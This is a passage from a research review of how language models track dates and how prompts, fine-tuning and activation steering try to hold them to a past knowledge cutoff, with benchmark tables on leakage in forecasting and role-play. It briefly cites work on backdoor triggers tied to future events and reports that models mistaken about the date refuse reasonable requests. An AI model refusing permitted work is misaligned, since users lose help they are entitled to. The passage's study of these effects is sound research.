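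The same weakness affected what the models wrote. Higuchi and colleagues gave each model the start of a sentence and measured how often it produced a grammatical whole:

| Start of sentence | No tags in training | Tags for three steps | Tags for all five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 symbols | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 symbols | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 symbols | 82% | 88% | 83% |

Their explanation splits the prediction into two parts. Let *x* be the prompt, *y* the continuation and *j* the tag. Then

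p(*y* | *x*) = Σⱼ p(*y* | *x*, *j*) × p(*j* | *x*).

The first factor is the prediction of the continuation given the tag, which tagged training makes easier to learn. The second is the estimate of the tag from the prompt, which a model practices less when it often receives the tag. If an untagged prompt is short, this estimate is poor and makes the whole prediction poor. A long prompt makes the tag easy to estimate, so the improvement in the first factor shows in the overall prediction.

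If the result carries over to real text and to dates, a model trained on date tags would respond well to a tag for 1913. It might be worse than an ordinary model at inferring the period from one undated sentence in old-fashioned English, but catch up if given a page of text from the period, which is easy to supply.

Hubinger and colleagues' version of tagging might avoid the problem, because the model would learn to predict the tags and so practice estimating p(*j* | *x*). Neither Higuchi and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues trained their models to predict the tags. Gao and colleagues left the tags out of the loss because including them slightly hurt performance on their tests.

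### Fine-tuning a model to another year

Retraining a large model with tags is expensive, so other researchers have tried to shift a pretrained model to a different year. *Set the Clock* uses 20,148 questions that GPT-4 wrote from Wikipedia tables. Each question has at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. The researchers checked 200 by hand and found 92.5 percent correct.

Researchers aligned LLaMA2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters and a cutoff of September 2022, to a target year in two ways. First, they added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five example questions and their answers for that year. Second, they fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions paired with the answers that were right in the target year, with no date in the prompt. They chose questions the model could already answer correctly at least some of the time, so that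 the training would bring out existing knowledge instead of adding new facts.

For 2022, the prompt and fine-tuning worked about equally well, raising the F1 score from 17.2 to 27.4 and 27.9 respectively. For 2021, fine-tuning had a larger advantage, scoring 29.2 against 25.9 for the prompt and 19.8 for the original model. The researchers also scored each answer against whichever year's correct answer it matched best. Fine-tuning for 2022 barely changed that score, which went from 55.9 to 55.4. Fine-tuning apparently made the model give more recent answers without much changing how many it had stored.

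The researchers considered whether fine-tuning had only taught the model facts or a format for its answers. The model did not improve more on questions that resembled the training questions than on others. Training on answers from random years did not move the model towards recent years, so the year of the answers mattered.

Fine-tuning to the past also worked. A model aligned to 2010 scored up to 2.8 times as high on that year's answers as the original did. The easiest year to reach was 2019, three years before the cutoff, probably because the training data contained much less about 2021 and 2022. This shows that a model can learn, from examples with no dates, to prefer the facts of a particular year, though it may still use what it knows about later years. The questions all have short answers, and a model that gives the right team for 2010 could still mention later events in an essay.

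In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) moved a model much further back in time with a narrower set of examples. They fine-tuned it on outdated names for birds, and it then behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century, even on subjects unrelated to birds.

If the model is a predictor, the safety argument relies on this inference. The person most likely to use those names is someone writing when they were current, who would also have nineteenth-century views on other things. However, a model playing a Victorian would behave the same way, so the result does not show that the model had lost its modern knowledge or would forecast without it. It does suggest that a model groups features of a period together, so an excerpt in a prompt might bring in the period's outlook along with its vocabulary. But a prompt leaves the parameters unchanged and may have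 a weaker effect than fine-tuning.

### Dates that belong to facts

Researchers can use probes to look for dates without relying on what a model writes. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to read time from the activations of language models and found that the models represent it roughly linearly. They also found individual "time neurons" whose activity follows historical dates. A probe of this kind might recover when a person lived from that person's name, but such a date is part of a stored fact and does not show whether the model represents the current date.

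Attention heads are components that move information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Park and colleagues (2025) identified "temporal heads" that support the recall of facts tied to a particular time, such as who held an office in a given year. They concluded that these heads play a causal role and that some respond to expressions of time without a number. A date stamp could work through these heads, since a model needs to connect a year with the facts of that year. But the heads can help find the fact for whichever year a question names without any estimate of the current year.

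*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price et al., 2024) found that probes on a model's activations could separate past events from future ones. Here "future" means after the model's training data ended, so the model has some internal signal of where its knowledge stops. This signal need not be a belief about today's date, because an event the model has never read about may look unfamiliar. For a prompt dated 1913, the signal would probably mark the events of 1914 as past, because the model has read a great deal about them.

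Some researchers have tried to change the period directly in the activations. An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, gave models instructions to answer as somebody from a particular era and had them do the same set of tasks for each era. They averaged the activations for an era and subtracted the modern average, which leaves a vector *v* that represents the era. They then refined this with activations from authentic old texts. While the model writes, they add the vector to its activations *h* at one of its layers:

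*h* + λ × ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖.

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of the activation vector, and λ sets the strength of the change, between 0.05 and 0.15 of that length.

With the vector for early modern English, a model began to write "thou" and "hath" without being told to. The averages for the study's four eras lay in chronological order along a smooth curve in both English and Chinese. An and colleagues interpret this as a continuous internal timeline along which they can move the model, and say that doing so restricts its access to later knowledge.

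Their eras are very broad, however. In English, "modern" runs from 1700 to the present, so the method as described cannot separate 1913 from 2023. Their clearest examples concern differences in spelling and grammar, which a model could represent as something like a dialect. They recognized this problem and removed the main directions associated with style from one version of the vector, to test whether period reasoning remained. But the vectors come partly from text the model wrote when instructed to imitate each era, so the steered model may reproduce its own idea of a medieval writer, with any anachronisms that idea contains.

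### Two estimates of the current year

The most direct evidence of what date a model treats as the present comes from two measures by van Adrichem and colleagues. They are called here the stated year, which is the model's answer when asked directly, and the tense year, which is the point at which the model stops using the past tense.

The tense year comes from pretraining. Across 13 base models, it differed from the training data cutoff by 10 months on average. An older method, which looks for the period of text that a model predicts best, was off by 2.7 years. Van Adrichem and colleagues also counted how often each verb form followed "In [year] there" in samples of the training data. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was pretrained in two stages on different data. The counts gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second, and the tense year of the 7-billion-parameter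 version moved from 2022 to 2024.

A table of counts can have an accurate tense year even though it has no beliefs, so a model can have one without any real belief about today's date. The tense year still matters for what the model writes, because a model continuing a diary from 1988 has to treat 1995 as the future.

To find where OLMo 2 represents the year that determines a verb's tense, van Adrichem and colleagues ran the model on two prompts with different years and copied part of the activations from one run into the other. If the copied part carries that information, the verb's tense should change to match the other year. Copying a single direction in the activations at the last token of the year, across layers 4 to 22, was enough to change the tense. In the early layers, the swap also worked with four-digit numbers that were not years. The model therefore seems to look up a tense for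 a number that looks like a year, much as it looks up a capital for a country.

They found no comparable mechanism for the stated year. When they switched off parts of the model, the parts that mattered changed with the wording of the question, and the most important token was often the first one in the prompt.

They then tried to move both years together in the version with 1 billion parameters. They put "The current year is" and a target year in the system prompt, having first fine-tuned the model on examples with a prompt of that form. In a separate test they shifted every year in the fine-tuning data by a fixed number and gave no year in the prompt. They also edited the model's parameters directly, once to change the stated year and once to change the tense year. Each cell below gives the stated year first and the tense year after it:

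| Target | Year in system prompt | Shifted years in fine-tuning | Edit aimed at stated year | Edit aimed at tense year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |

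The system prompt set the stated year exactly for 94.6 percent of the 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, and the tense year for 1.7 percent. The tense year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt. Fine-tuning on shifted years could move it somewhat into the future but not into the past. Editing the parameters moved the tense year to within six years of each of the eight targets tested, but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023.

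This is a problem for short date stamps. A model may report the date in the prompt but keep writing from its old tense year, an error that careful historical prose has to avoid. Asking a model for the year is therefore a poor check on whether the date stamp has worked.

The failure may not be complete, however. In Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family, the tense year of the 27-billion-parameter model matched the prompt for 53 percent of targets, compared with 1 percent for the 9-billion-parameter model. The prompts were also very short. A page of authentic text from 1913 contains dozens of verbs and references that place its writer in time, and it might move the tense year more than one sentence can. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test this.

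### Assistants and the present date

The year a model gives as the current one matters most in everyday use, and it becomes consistent late in training. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the small base version of OLMo 2 for the current year with ten prompts. Its answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it gave its chosen year a probability of about 6 percent. After the first stage of post-training, the model answered 2023 to every prompt, with a probability of about 60 percent.

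Post-training seems to teach the model to give a consistent year, and the years in the examples seem to largely determine which one. When the researchers removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more from the post-training data, the model still gave the same year in response to every prompt, but that year was 2021. When they shifted the years in those data, the model's answer shifted with them.

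An assistant without a date in its prompt therefore tends to assume a year close to that of its post-training examples, however long it stays in use. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite 2025 reports by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, as evidence that a model's mistake about its cutoff can lead it to refuse reasonable requests. This is presumably because a model that takes its cutoff for the present has reason to treat a question about anything later as an error or a trick.

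The usual remedy is to put a date in the system prompt, but models differ in how far they accept it. In tests by van Adrichem and colleagues, the Qwen 3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters stated the year in the prompt for every target date. Among Google's open Gemma 3 models, the one with 12 billion parameters did so for 99 percent of targets and the one with 27 billion for only 30 percent. Many of the targets were centuries away from the training data, and a model is arguably right to doubt a prompt dated 2223. The figures count exact matches across the whole range of dates, so they do not show how often the larger Gemma model would reject an ordinary date such as today's.

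## Question tests: what models still reveal after being told to forget

A model can correctly report the date in its prompt and still use later knowledge to answer questions. Researchers test for this with questions whose right answer depends on the date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* applies this method to knowledge cutoffs set by a prompt. Its main finding is that models usually withhold a later event when asked about it directly, but seldom withhold its consequences.

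### Events, words and consequences

The test has 675 items about facts that changed on a known date. With a cutoff in 2022, a model should name Joe Biden as US president, even if its training data cover Donald Trump's return to office. The researchers rephrased open questions as yes-or-no questions. For example, with a cutoff of 1956, a model has to say whether female athletes may compete in Olympic shooting events.

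In another 303 items, the model must say what a word means. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the ticking of a clock, not the video app. With a cutoff of 2018, the model should reply that "deepfake" has no clear definition.

The remaining 689 items are counterfactual. They ask about the effects of an event that happened after the cutoff, without mentioning the event. One asks for the year of the Tokyo Olympics, with a cutoff of 2018. The correct answer is 2020, because the COVID-19 pandemic had not yet delayed the Games to 2021. Another asks how NVIDIA's share price will perform in 2023, as seen from 2021. The expected answer is gradual growth, because the generative AI boom that drove the price up followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

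For the factual and counterfactual items, the model chooses between two options, one that fits its real knowledge cutoff and one that fits the prompted cutoff. The researchers count a success if adding the cutoff prompt changes the model's choice. The prompt also tells the model to give only its answer.

The word items need a different rule because the model writes its own definition. The researchers convert each definition into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and use the cosine between two embeddings to measure how similar they are. For a definition *o*, they calculate how far it leans towards the old meaning:

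cos(*o*, old) / (cos(*o*, old) + cos(*o*, new)).

An item counts as a success if this share is higher with the cutoff prompt than without it. Suppose the usual definition of "TikTok" has a similarity of 0.2 to the clock and 0.8 to the app, which gives a share of 0.20. A definition about clocks might raise the share to 0.70. A reworded definition of the app that raised it to 0.21 would also count as a success.

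The researchers tested two versions of the prompt on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 (a 2024 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek) and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Success rates averaged about 82.5 percent for facts, 70.0 percent for words and 19.2 percent for counterfactual items. Picking at random between two options would change the answer about half the time, so the models kept the later answer on counterfactual items far more often than chance.

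### Why consequences are harder to hold back

A question about the president is directly about the fact that changed, so the model can recall when Trump returned to office, compare that date with the cutoff and answer Biden. The Olympic question doesn't mention the pandemic. To leave out later knowledge, the model has to recognize that "2021" depends on a postponement, recall that the postponement came after 2018, and work out which year people expected before it. Checking whether the answer is later than the cutoff doesn't help, because both 2020 and 2021 are.

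Real forecasting questions are usually more like the Olympic item. Someone testing a model's forecast of airline revenue for 2020 cannot list everything the model should disregard, and naming the pandemic would reveal it.

Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer, did much better on the counterfactual items. The researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 with two ordinary models:

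| Model | Factual | Words | Counterfactual | Counterfactual, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.1% | 66.7% | 72.3% | 70.1% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 89.9% | 56.8% | 47.8% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6% | 57.8% | 15.2% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 74.6% | 14.4% | 20.1% |

DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 from the same base model, and their factual scores are close, so R1's advantage probably comes from reasoning rather than better recall of dates. The prompt tells every model to think silently, but an ordinary model has to start its answer at once, while a reasoning model can first work through the steps that the Olympic question requires. The reasoning models had no clear advantage on words, where there is little to work out.

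The researchers also suggest that the failures may come from undated training text and from post-training that may never have included examples with a prompted cutoff. They did not test either explanation.

### What a changed answer proves

A model can change its answer to follow an instruction while still using what it knows. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, which reuses the same items, gives an example. A model whose memory was supposed to end in December 2020 was asked whether El Salvador had adopted Bitcoin as legal tender. Told to reason step by step, it wrote that the country's legislature voted for the law on June 9, 2021, added that it had no information about events after its cutoff, and answered "No". The item counts as a success because the final answer is correct.

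Some of the expected answers require knowledge from after the cutoff. One counterfactual item, with a cutoff of 2010, asks which country hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations. Equatorial Guinea hosted it after Morocco withdrew, and the expected answer is Morocco. But the Confederation of African Football chose Morocco only in January 2011, so a model that knew nothing after 2009 could only guess. Another item, with a cutoff of 2005, asks when the YouTube Partner Program began, and the expected answer is "Never launched". YouTube did not exist in 2004, so a person from that year would have asked what it was.

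For other items, it is unclear what an uninformed forecaster would have said. According to the answer key, someone whose knowledge ended before 2016 would expect that EU citizens could still work freely in Britain in 2021. But Parliament had passed the law for a referendum on EU membership in December 2015, and a careful forecaster would have given some weight to a vote to leave.

GPT-4o generated the factual and counterfactual items and part of the word list. The researchers then had three other models answer each question without a cutoff, discarded an item only if all three failed to give the expected answer, and reviewed the rest by hand. Errors still got through. In one printed item, the question is whether Greenland is part of the European Economic Community, and the expected answers are "Yes" for the present and "No" for 1970. Greenland joined in 1973 and left in 1985, so a model that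 correctly answers "No" both times fails the item.

Because the test includes only facts that changed, it can't detect a model that simply reverses its usual answer whenever it sees a cutoff prompt. Such a model would score 100 percent on the two-option questions. The scoring rule also counts a change in the wrong direction, from an outdated answer to the current one, as a success.

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* fixes some of these problems. It keeps only the factual and counterfactual questions that every tested model answers correctly without a cutoff, and it gives the counterfactual questions four options. It then reports two scores for them. The soft score counts any move away from the present-day answer, and the hard score counts only the answer that is right for the cutoff. With the first of the two original prompts, the results were:

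| Model | Factual | Counterfactual, soft | Counterfactual, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 56.7% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 51.4% | 39.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.7% | 68.3% | 61.6% |

About a quarter of Llama's changed answers were therefore wrong for the cutoff as well. For GPT-4o the share was about a ninth.

GPT-4o's counterfactual score is surprising because the same prompt gave 14.4 percent in the original test. A model guessing at random would avoid the known answer half the time with two options and three-quarters of the time with four, so the extra options may explain part of the rise. They do not explain why GPT-4o chose the right option in half the cases. The selection of questions also differed between the tests. Counterfactual questions were still harder than factual ones for all three models, but the size of the gap seems to depend heavily on the test's design.

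The same work adds a set of 900 wars, battles and other events, 100 per century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. The question is always whether an event of that name has ever occurred. The cutoff falls in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier, and the model has already shown that it knows the event's date.

When questions named the event outright, Llama 3.3 70B with the basic prompt correctly denied the event in 67.3 percent of cases if the cutoff was the year of the event, and in 74.9 percent if it was nine years earlier. The basic prompt therefore failed more than a quarter of the time, though other wordings did better. Since the right answer under every cutoff is "No", a general tendency to say no would also raise the score.

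### Characters who do not know the rest of their story

Role-play raises a similar problem. Someone talking to a model that plays Harry Potter in his first year at school may not want to hear whom he marries. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *TIMECHARA*, built the first large test of this. They chose 14 characters from four series of novels (*Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*) and fixed each at stated points in the story. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to extract and summarize scenes from the books, then turned the summaries into interview questions.

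Of the 10,895 items, 2,923 are "future" questions about events the character has not yet lived through. For example, first-year Harry has to describe his feelings when he and his friend Ron took an enchanted car to school, which happens in the second book. A good answer shows no knowledge of the journey. Other questions concern past events the character witnessed or missed, general knowledge of the story so far, and false claims the character should correct. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the answers, using a note on what the character should know at that point.

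Ahn and colleagues ran their main comparison on 600 items, 200 of them future questions. The prompt gave the character's place in the story and told the model not to mention anything later. GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to only 46.0 percent of the future questions, compared with 90.0 percent of questions about events the character had witnessed. GPT-4 Turbo scored 46.5 percent on future questions. Step-by-step reasoning, worked examples or revising its own answer raised this by two points at most. Giving GPT-4 Turbo passages retrieved from the novels lowered its score to 33.5 percent, presumably because many came from later chapters. With only earlier passages, it scored 50.0 percent.

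The proposed fix, Narrative-Experts, splits the task into steps that use the same model. One step identifies the book and chapter of the event in the question and labels it past or future. If the event is in the future, the final prompt contains a hint that the character should not answer the question or mention anything later. If it is in the past, another step checks whether the character was present. On future questions, this raised GPT-4o's score to 94.5 percent and GPT-4 Turbo's to 92.5 percent. Weaker models gained less, with GPT-3.5 rising from 29.0 to 47.5 percent.

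The added steps took extra time and money, and they sometimes mislabelled events. GPT-4o's score on events that the character had witnessed fell from 90.0 to 83.0 percent. The judge also rated its answers slightly less true to the character's personality, partly because a character who knows nothing about a subject has less to say.

The fix depends on the same later knowledge that it hides. To keep first-year Harry from discussing the enchanted car, the model has to use the fact that the journey comes in the second book. This suits role-play, where the user only cares about what the character says, but it would not stop silent leakage. If someone asked Harry early in his first year whether he trusts Professor Quirrell, the temporal step should not flag the question, because Harry has already met him. But the model's answer could draw on the book's ending, which exposes Quirrell as a villain,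 and be more suspicious than Harry's would have been.

A character's values can also change during a story. *ArcANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model reflects such changes by asking the same question at several points in the story. In one example, a former bully asks Harry for help ten years later. Harry should refuse early in the series, hesitate in the middle, and agree near the end. The dataset covers 87 characters in 19 books. A language model scores each response from 1 to 100 against a reference response for that stage of the story.

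In the main comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 52.4 when the prompt gave only the character and the chapter, and 52.1 with the TIMECHARA prompt format. A description of how the character had changed up to that chapter raised the score to 62.4, the best result among six kinds of context. It beat the next-best context by only 0.5 points on scenes taken from the book, but by 7.7 points on situations outside the book's world, where the model had no passage to draw on.

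So telling a model what a character cannot yet know does little to make the character think as he did at that time. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the same automated process produced both the character descriptions and the reference responses, which weakens the comparison. But a description of a different character did not bring the same gain, so the format alone cannot explain the result.

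### Historical figures asked about later events

Real people have a clearer limit on their knowledge than fictional ones, because they cannot know what happened after they died. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked the models who was US president in years before and after each death. When they were not playing a role, the models answered every question correctly.

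When playing a person from the past, the models seldom declined to answer questions about the years after that person's death. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters declined 18.7 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6 percent. Google's Gemma 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano declined less than 3 percent of the time. Llama often declined and then answered anyway. As Marie Curie, it wrote that it did not know who the 46th president was, decided to ask her husband Pierre, who died in 1906, and reported that "he told me it's Joe Biden".

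The basic prompt contained only an instruction to play the role and output the answer, with no mention of a limit on knowledge. Bai and colleagues accept that some users would want the character to answer anyway. The low figures therefore show what models do by default more than whether they can hold knowledge back.

A model that applied a cutoff at the wrong year would abruptly start declining to answer at that year. For Llama and Claude, the likelihood of declining rose gradually around the year of death, which suggests that they had no definite cutoff. Linear probes on Llama's activations correctly classified whether a character was dead about 85 percent of the time in role-play, and almost always without it. When the probes classified whether the character was dead in a particular year, they were less accurate for years closer to the death.

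Bai and colleagues then wrote a stricter prompt, which gave the year of death and told the model to compare it with the date of the event. This raised Llama's refusal rate on questions about later years by 75.5 percentage points and Gemma's by 66.1 points. It also made the models less accurate on the questions they did answer, by 6.5 and 8.1 points compared with ordinary role-play.

Ordinary role-play had already reduced accuracy on yes-or-no questions about the release years of artworks, from 85.0 to 38.6 percent for Llama and from 93.0 to 81.8 percent for Gemma. Placing a model in the past can therefore damage knowledge it should keep, and a test with questions only about later events would miss this.

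*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether a model knows the limits of a character's knowledge and whether it keeps to them. Its 40 characters, real and fictional, come from five cultural regions. To take an invented example, a model playing a medieval poet might have to say whether the poet knows what a smartphone is. In a separate run, the model answers a factual question about smartphones, with four possible answers and a fifth option to decline, which is the correct choice.

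GPT-4o recognized the limit in 91.3 percent of cases but declined the factual question in only 18.9 percent, about the rate expected from choosing randomly among five options. Newer models declined more often. GPT-5.5 recognized the limit in 86.9 percent of cases and declined in 45.2 percent, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash recognized it in 94.0 percent and declined in 64.4 percent. These figures combine modern concepts with people and things from outside the character's world, such as a contemporary celebrity. The gap between recognizing the limit and declining was larger for those people and things, so the combined figures probably overstate the problem for dates alone.

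Most of the factual answers were not lucky guesses. Han and colleagues checked this for the items from outside the character's world by having the model play the person the item asked about, then questioning it about that person. In five of the six models, 78 to 100 percent of the correct answers that should have been refusals passed this check.

The gap also varied by region, averaging 58.5 percent for Spanish characters, 50.2 percent for British and American ones, and 38.9 percent for Korean ones. Han and colleagues think models may be worse at suppressing knowledge in roles that their training data cover well. Ding and colleagues describe a related pattern for prompted cutoffs, in which models that recall later events better often leak more. They argue that permanently erasing facts from a model would not solve this, because the facts it has to hold back change with the date in each prompt.

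A refusal, like a disclaimer, can reveal that the model is still answering from the present. In *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o played Ilya Petrov, an Orthodox monk in a remote Russian monastery in 1125, and was asked who directed the film *Inception*. It replied that the question concerned "events far beyond our time". A real monk would more likely have asked what a film was, because he could not have known that it belonged to the future.

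The questions in *Chronologic* allow for this kind of failure because models write their answers freely. Underwood and colleagues included 62 questions that call for information nobody had at the stated date, which a model should decline to answer or answer with suitable uncertainty. They avoided multiple choice because recognizing a good answer is easier than writing one. Reasoning models could usually tell that their own poor answers were weak when these were offered as options. Similarly, a model that picks 2020 from a list in the Olympic question could still describe empty stadiums if asked for a paragraph about the Tokyo Games.

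## How the wording of the prompt changes the leakage

A model may leak a later fact in response to one prompt but not another. Ding and colleagues compared prompts that set the same limit in different words. Some gave only a date, as in "Assume today is May 1, 2009". Others restricted the model's knowledge directly, as in "Use only information available before May 1, 2009". The direct restriction led to less leakage, both in questions about single events and in lists of facts about a topic. Models also leaked less when the restriction came before the question than when it came after.

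Ding and colleagues conclude that models respond to surface wording and have no stable concept of a cutoff. However, the two sentences give slightly different instructions. "Assume today is May 1, 2009" sets a date without asking the model to leave anything out, and an assistant could take it as a premise for working out somebody's age. The effect of position is harder to explain by ambiguity. One possible reason is that a language model processes text from left to right, so what it computes for a word depends only on earlier words. If the cutoff comes last, what the model computes for the word "Twitter" cannot take the 2009 date into account.

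### Five prompts for a share price

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured how much five kinds of prompt changed leakage in the same models, which were 2024 versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These are several generations behind today's models.

In one of Liu and colleagues' four tasks, the model had to predict the share price of a large American technology company exactly one year after the date in the prompt. The dates to predict ran from September 2022 to September 2023, so the models could have seen the real prices in training. Liu and colleagues first asked for each price without a cutoff and dropped any that a model could not recall. They counted an answer as a leak if it missed the real price by less than 3 percent of the price on the prompt's date. For a share that cost $100 on that date and $150 a year later, any answer between $147 and $153 was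 a leak.

The basic prompt was a date stamp, "If you are at" a certain date, followed by the question. A second version added "you should not use the information after" that date. Another asked for step-by-step reasoning that began with the true price on that date. The worked example described a person who travels back from 2024 to 2023 and no longer knows the lottery numbers. For the self-check, the researchers asked the model whether its answer had used later information and let it replace the answer.

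The table gives the percentage of leaked answers and, after the slash, the average distance in dollars from the forecasts of human analysts.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date stamp only | 86.56% / 72 | 86.61% / 66 | 36.21% / 78 |
| Instruction not to use later information | 7.15% / 491 | 43.89% / 84 | 5.91% / 85 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 5.37% / 471 | 79.65% / 74 | 7.74% / 181 |
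| Worked example | 69.73% / 78 | 70.49% / 67 | 11.47% / 55 |
| Self-check | 5.42% / 176 | 25.96% / 183 | 6.55% / 68 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt nearly stopped GPT-4o from giving the real price. Without that sentence, Claude gave the real price as often as GPT-4o did, but with it Claude still gave the real price in almost half its answers.

The exact rates are doubtful. In the 2025 preprint's breakdown by company, GPT-4o with the date stamp alone leaked in 59 to 84 percent of answers for the six companies with results, so the average across them cannot be 86.56 percent. With the added instruction, the range was 0.5 to 3.8 percent, so leakage falls about as steeply in both sets of figures.

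When GPT-4o avoided the real price, the average distance between its answers and the analysts' forecasts rose from about $72 to $491. Most of these shares cost less than $400 at the time, so some answers must have been several times too high.

Share splits may explain part of the gap between GPT-4o's error and Claude's. Amazon and Alphabet each split their shares into 20 in mid-2022, after most of the test's cutoffs but before the dates to predict. Someone in late 2021 would have forecast an Amazon price in the thousands of dollars, while the real price a year later was around $100. If the analysts' figures allow for the splits, GPT-4o's huge error could partly come from leaving out later knowledge. Claude's small error would then be suspicious, because its forecasts would have allowed for splits nobody had yet announced. The published averages can't settle this, but the possibility makes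 distance from the analysts' figures a poor measure of how well a model plays a forecaster of 2021.

The leakage measure also misses some answers that depend on remembered prices. For example, a model that remembers a price of $150 and answers $160 to avoid repeating it passes the test.

### How close the event is to the cutoff

Liu and colleagues also asked for the exact dates of about 300 events from 2007 to 2022, such as disasters, election results and sports results, after two people had removed the events that somebody could have predicted. The date in the prompt was a week, a month or a year before the event, and the model could answer "I don't know". For instance, they told GPT-4o that it was January 11, 2012, and asked when the cruise ship Costa Concordia had run aground. It correctly answered January 13.

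This is a cleaner test than the share prices, because a model is very unlikely to guess an exact date. The percentages of leaked answers were:

| Model and prompt | One week | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, date stamp only | 67.3 | 34.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, added instruction | 38.0 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, self-check | 34.1 | 22.3 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date stamp only | 60.3 | 34.8 | 27.9 |
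| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, added instruction | 26.7 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-check | 2.7 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, date stamp only | 97.4 | 96.6 | 86.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, added instruction | 97.7 | 94.4 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, self-check | 20.0 | 7.1 | 3.8 |

Moving the cutoff from a week to a year before the event lowered GPT-4o's leakage more than adding the instruction did. The instruction reduced leakage in GPT-4o and Claude however far the cutoff was from the event. It had almost no effect on Gemini when the cutoff was close to the event, although the same kind of instruction had worked on Gemini for share prices. How well a model obeys a cutoff on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will obey one on another.

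Liu and colleagues think that models judge whether an event is past or future by loosely associating it with a period, which fails when two dates are close. The wording of the question may add to the problem. "What was the exact date when" implies that the event has already happened, which conflicts with the date in the prompt. If the event falls only days after that date, a model might reasonably infer that the user has the date slightly wrong. A user is less likely to be wrong by a whole year, so in that case the model has more reason to treat the event as unknown.

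Three newer models, all released in 2026, show the same pattern. Ding and colleagues reused the test with a mixture of wordings and cutoffs 1, 14 and 30 days before each event. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 leaked the event's date in 49.6 percent of answers at 1 day, 13.1 percent at 14 days and 7.2 percent at 30 days. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 48.0, 11.5 and 5.2 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview again leaked almost as often at 30 days as at 1 day, with rates of 44.0, 41.8 and 40.5 percent.

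Errors at this scale may not matter much to historians whose cutoffs fall decades before the events, but they matter a great deal to anyone testing a trading rule day by day, because every prediction concerns an event just past the cutoff.

### Facts about a topic and lists of papers

Changing the prompt had much less effect when the model had to produce several facts at once. In the Wikipedia task, the model wrote five short facts about a topic that had changed a lot after some year, such as Facebook. Another language model compared each fact with an archived version of the Wikipedia page and with the latest one. A fact that appeared only in the latest version counted as a leak, even if people already knew it at the time of the archived version and no editor had added it yet.

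Leakage stayed between 10 and 23 percent for all three models, and no model's rate moved by more than 3.5 points between the five prompts. GPT-4o leaked at 12.5 percent with the basic prompt and 10.2 percent with an explicit cutoff. In the preprint's list of full prompts, the basic prompt for this task contains no date, although a shorter summary of the benchmark shows an example with one. If Liu and colleagues used the listed version, GPT-4o leaked almost as little without a cutoff as with one. That would mean the rates are low mostly because many of the facts a model is likely to produce about a famous topic are old.

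Leakage changed little over two years of model progress. In Ding and colleagues' version of the task, the leakage rates were 13.3 percent for GPT-5.4, 15.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

The publication task gave the highest leakage rates. Liu and colleagues named a field of computer science and a date, such as July 1, 2016, and asked for the most notable papers published that year. For object detection, GPT-4o's list included two papers that first appeared in December 2016. With the date stamp alone, 82 percent of GPT-4o's lists, 78 percent of Gemini's and 66 percent of Claude's contained at least one paper from after the date. The instruction not to use later information raised the rate to 86 percent for GPT-4o and 81 percent for Claude, and left Gemini's almost unchanged.

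The counting rule inflates these figures because one late paper is enough to count the whole list, and the lists usually had five or six papers. If each paper in a list of five has a 35 percent chance of being too late, the chance that at least one is too late is 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88 percent. With the date stamp, 33 to 42 percent of individual papers were too late. Liu and colleagues give 50 percent as the natural baseline, which is about the rate for a model that picks papers from the right year and ignores the month.

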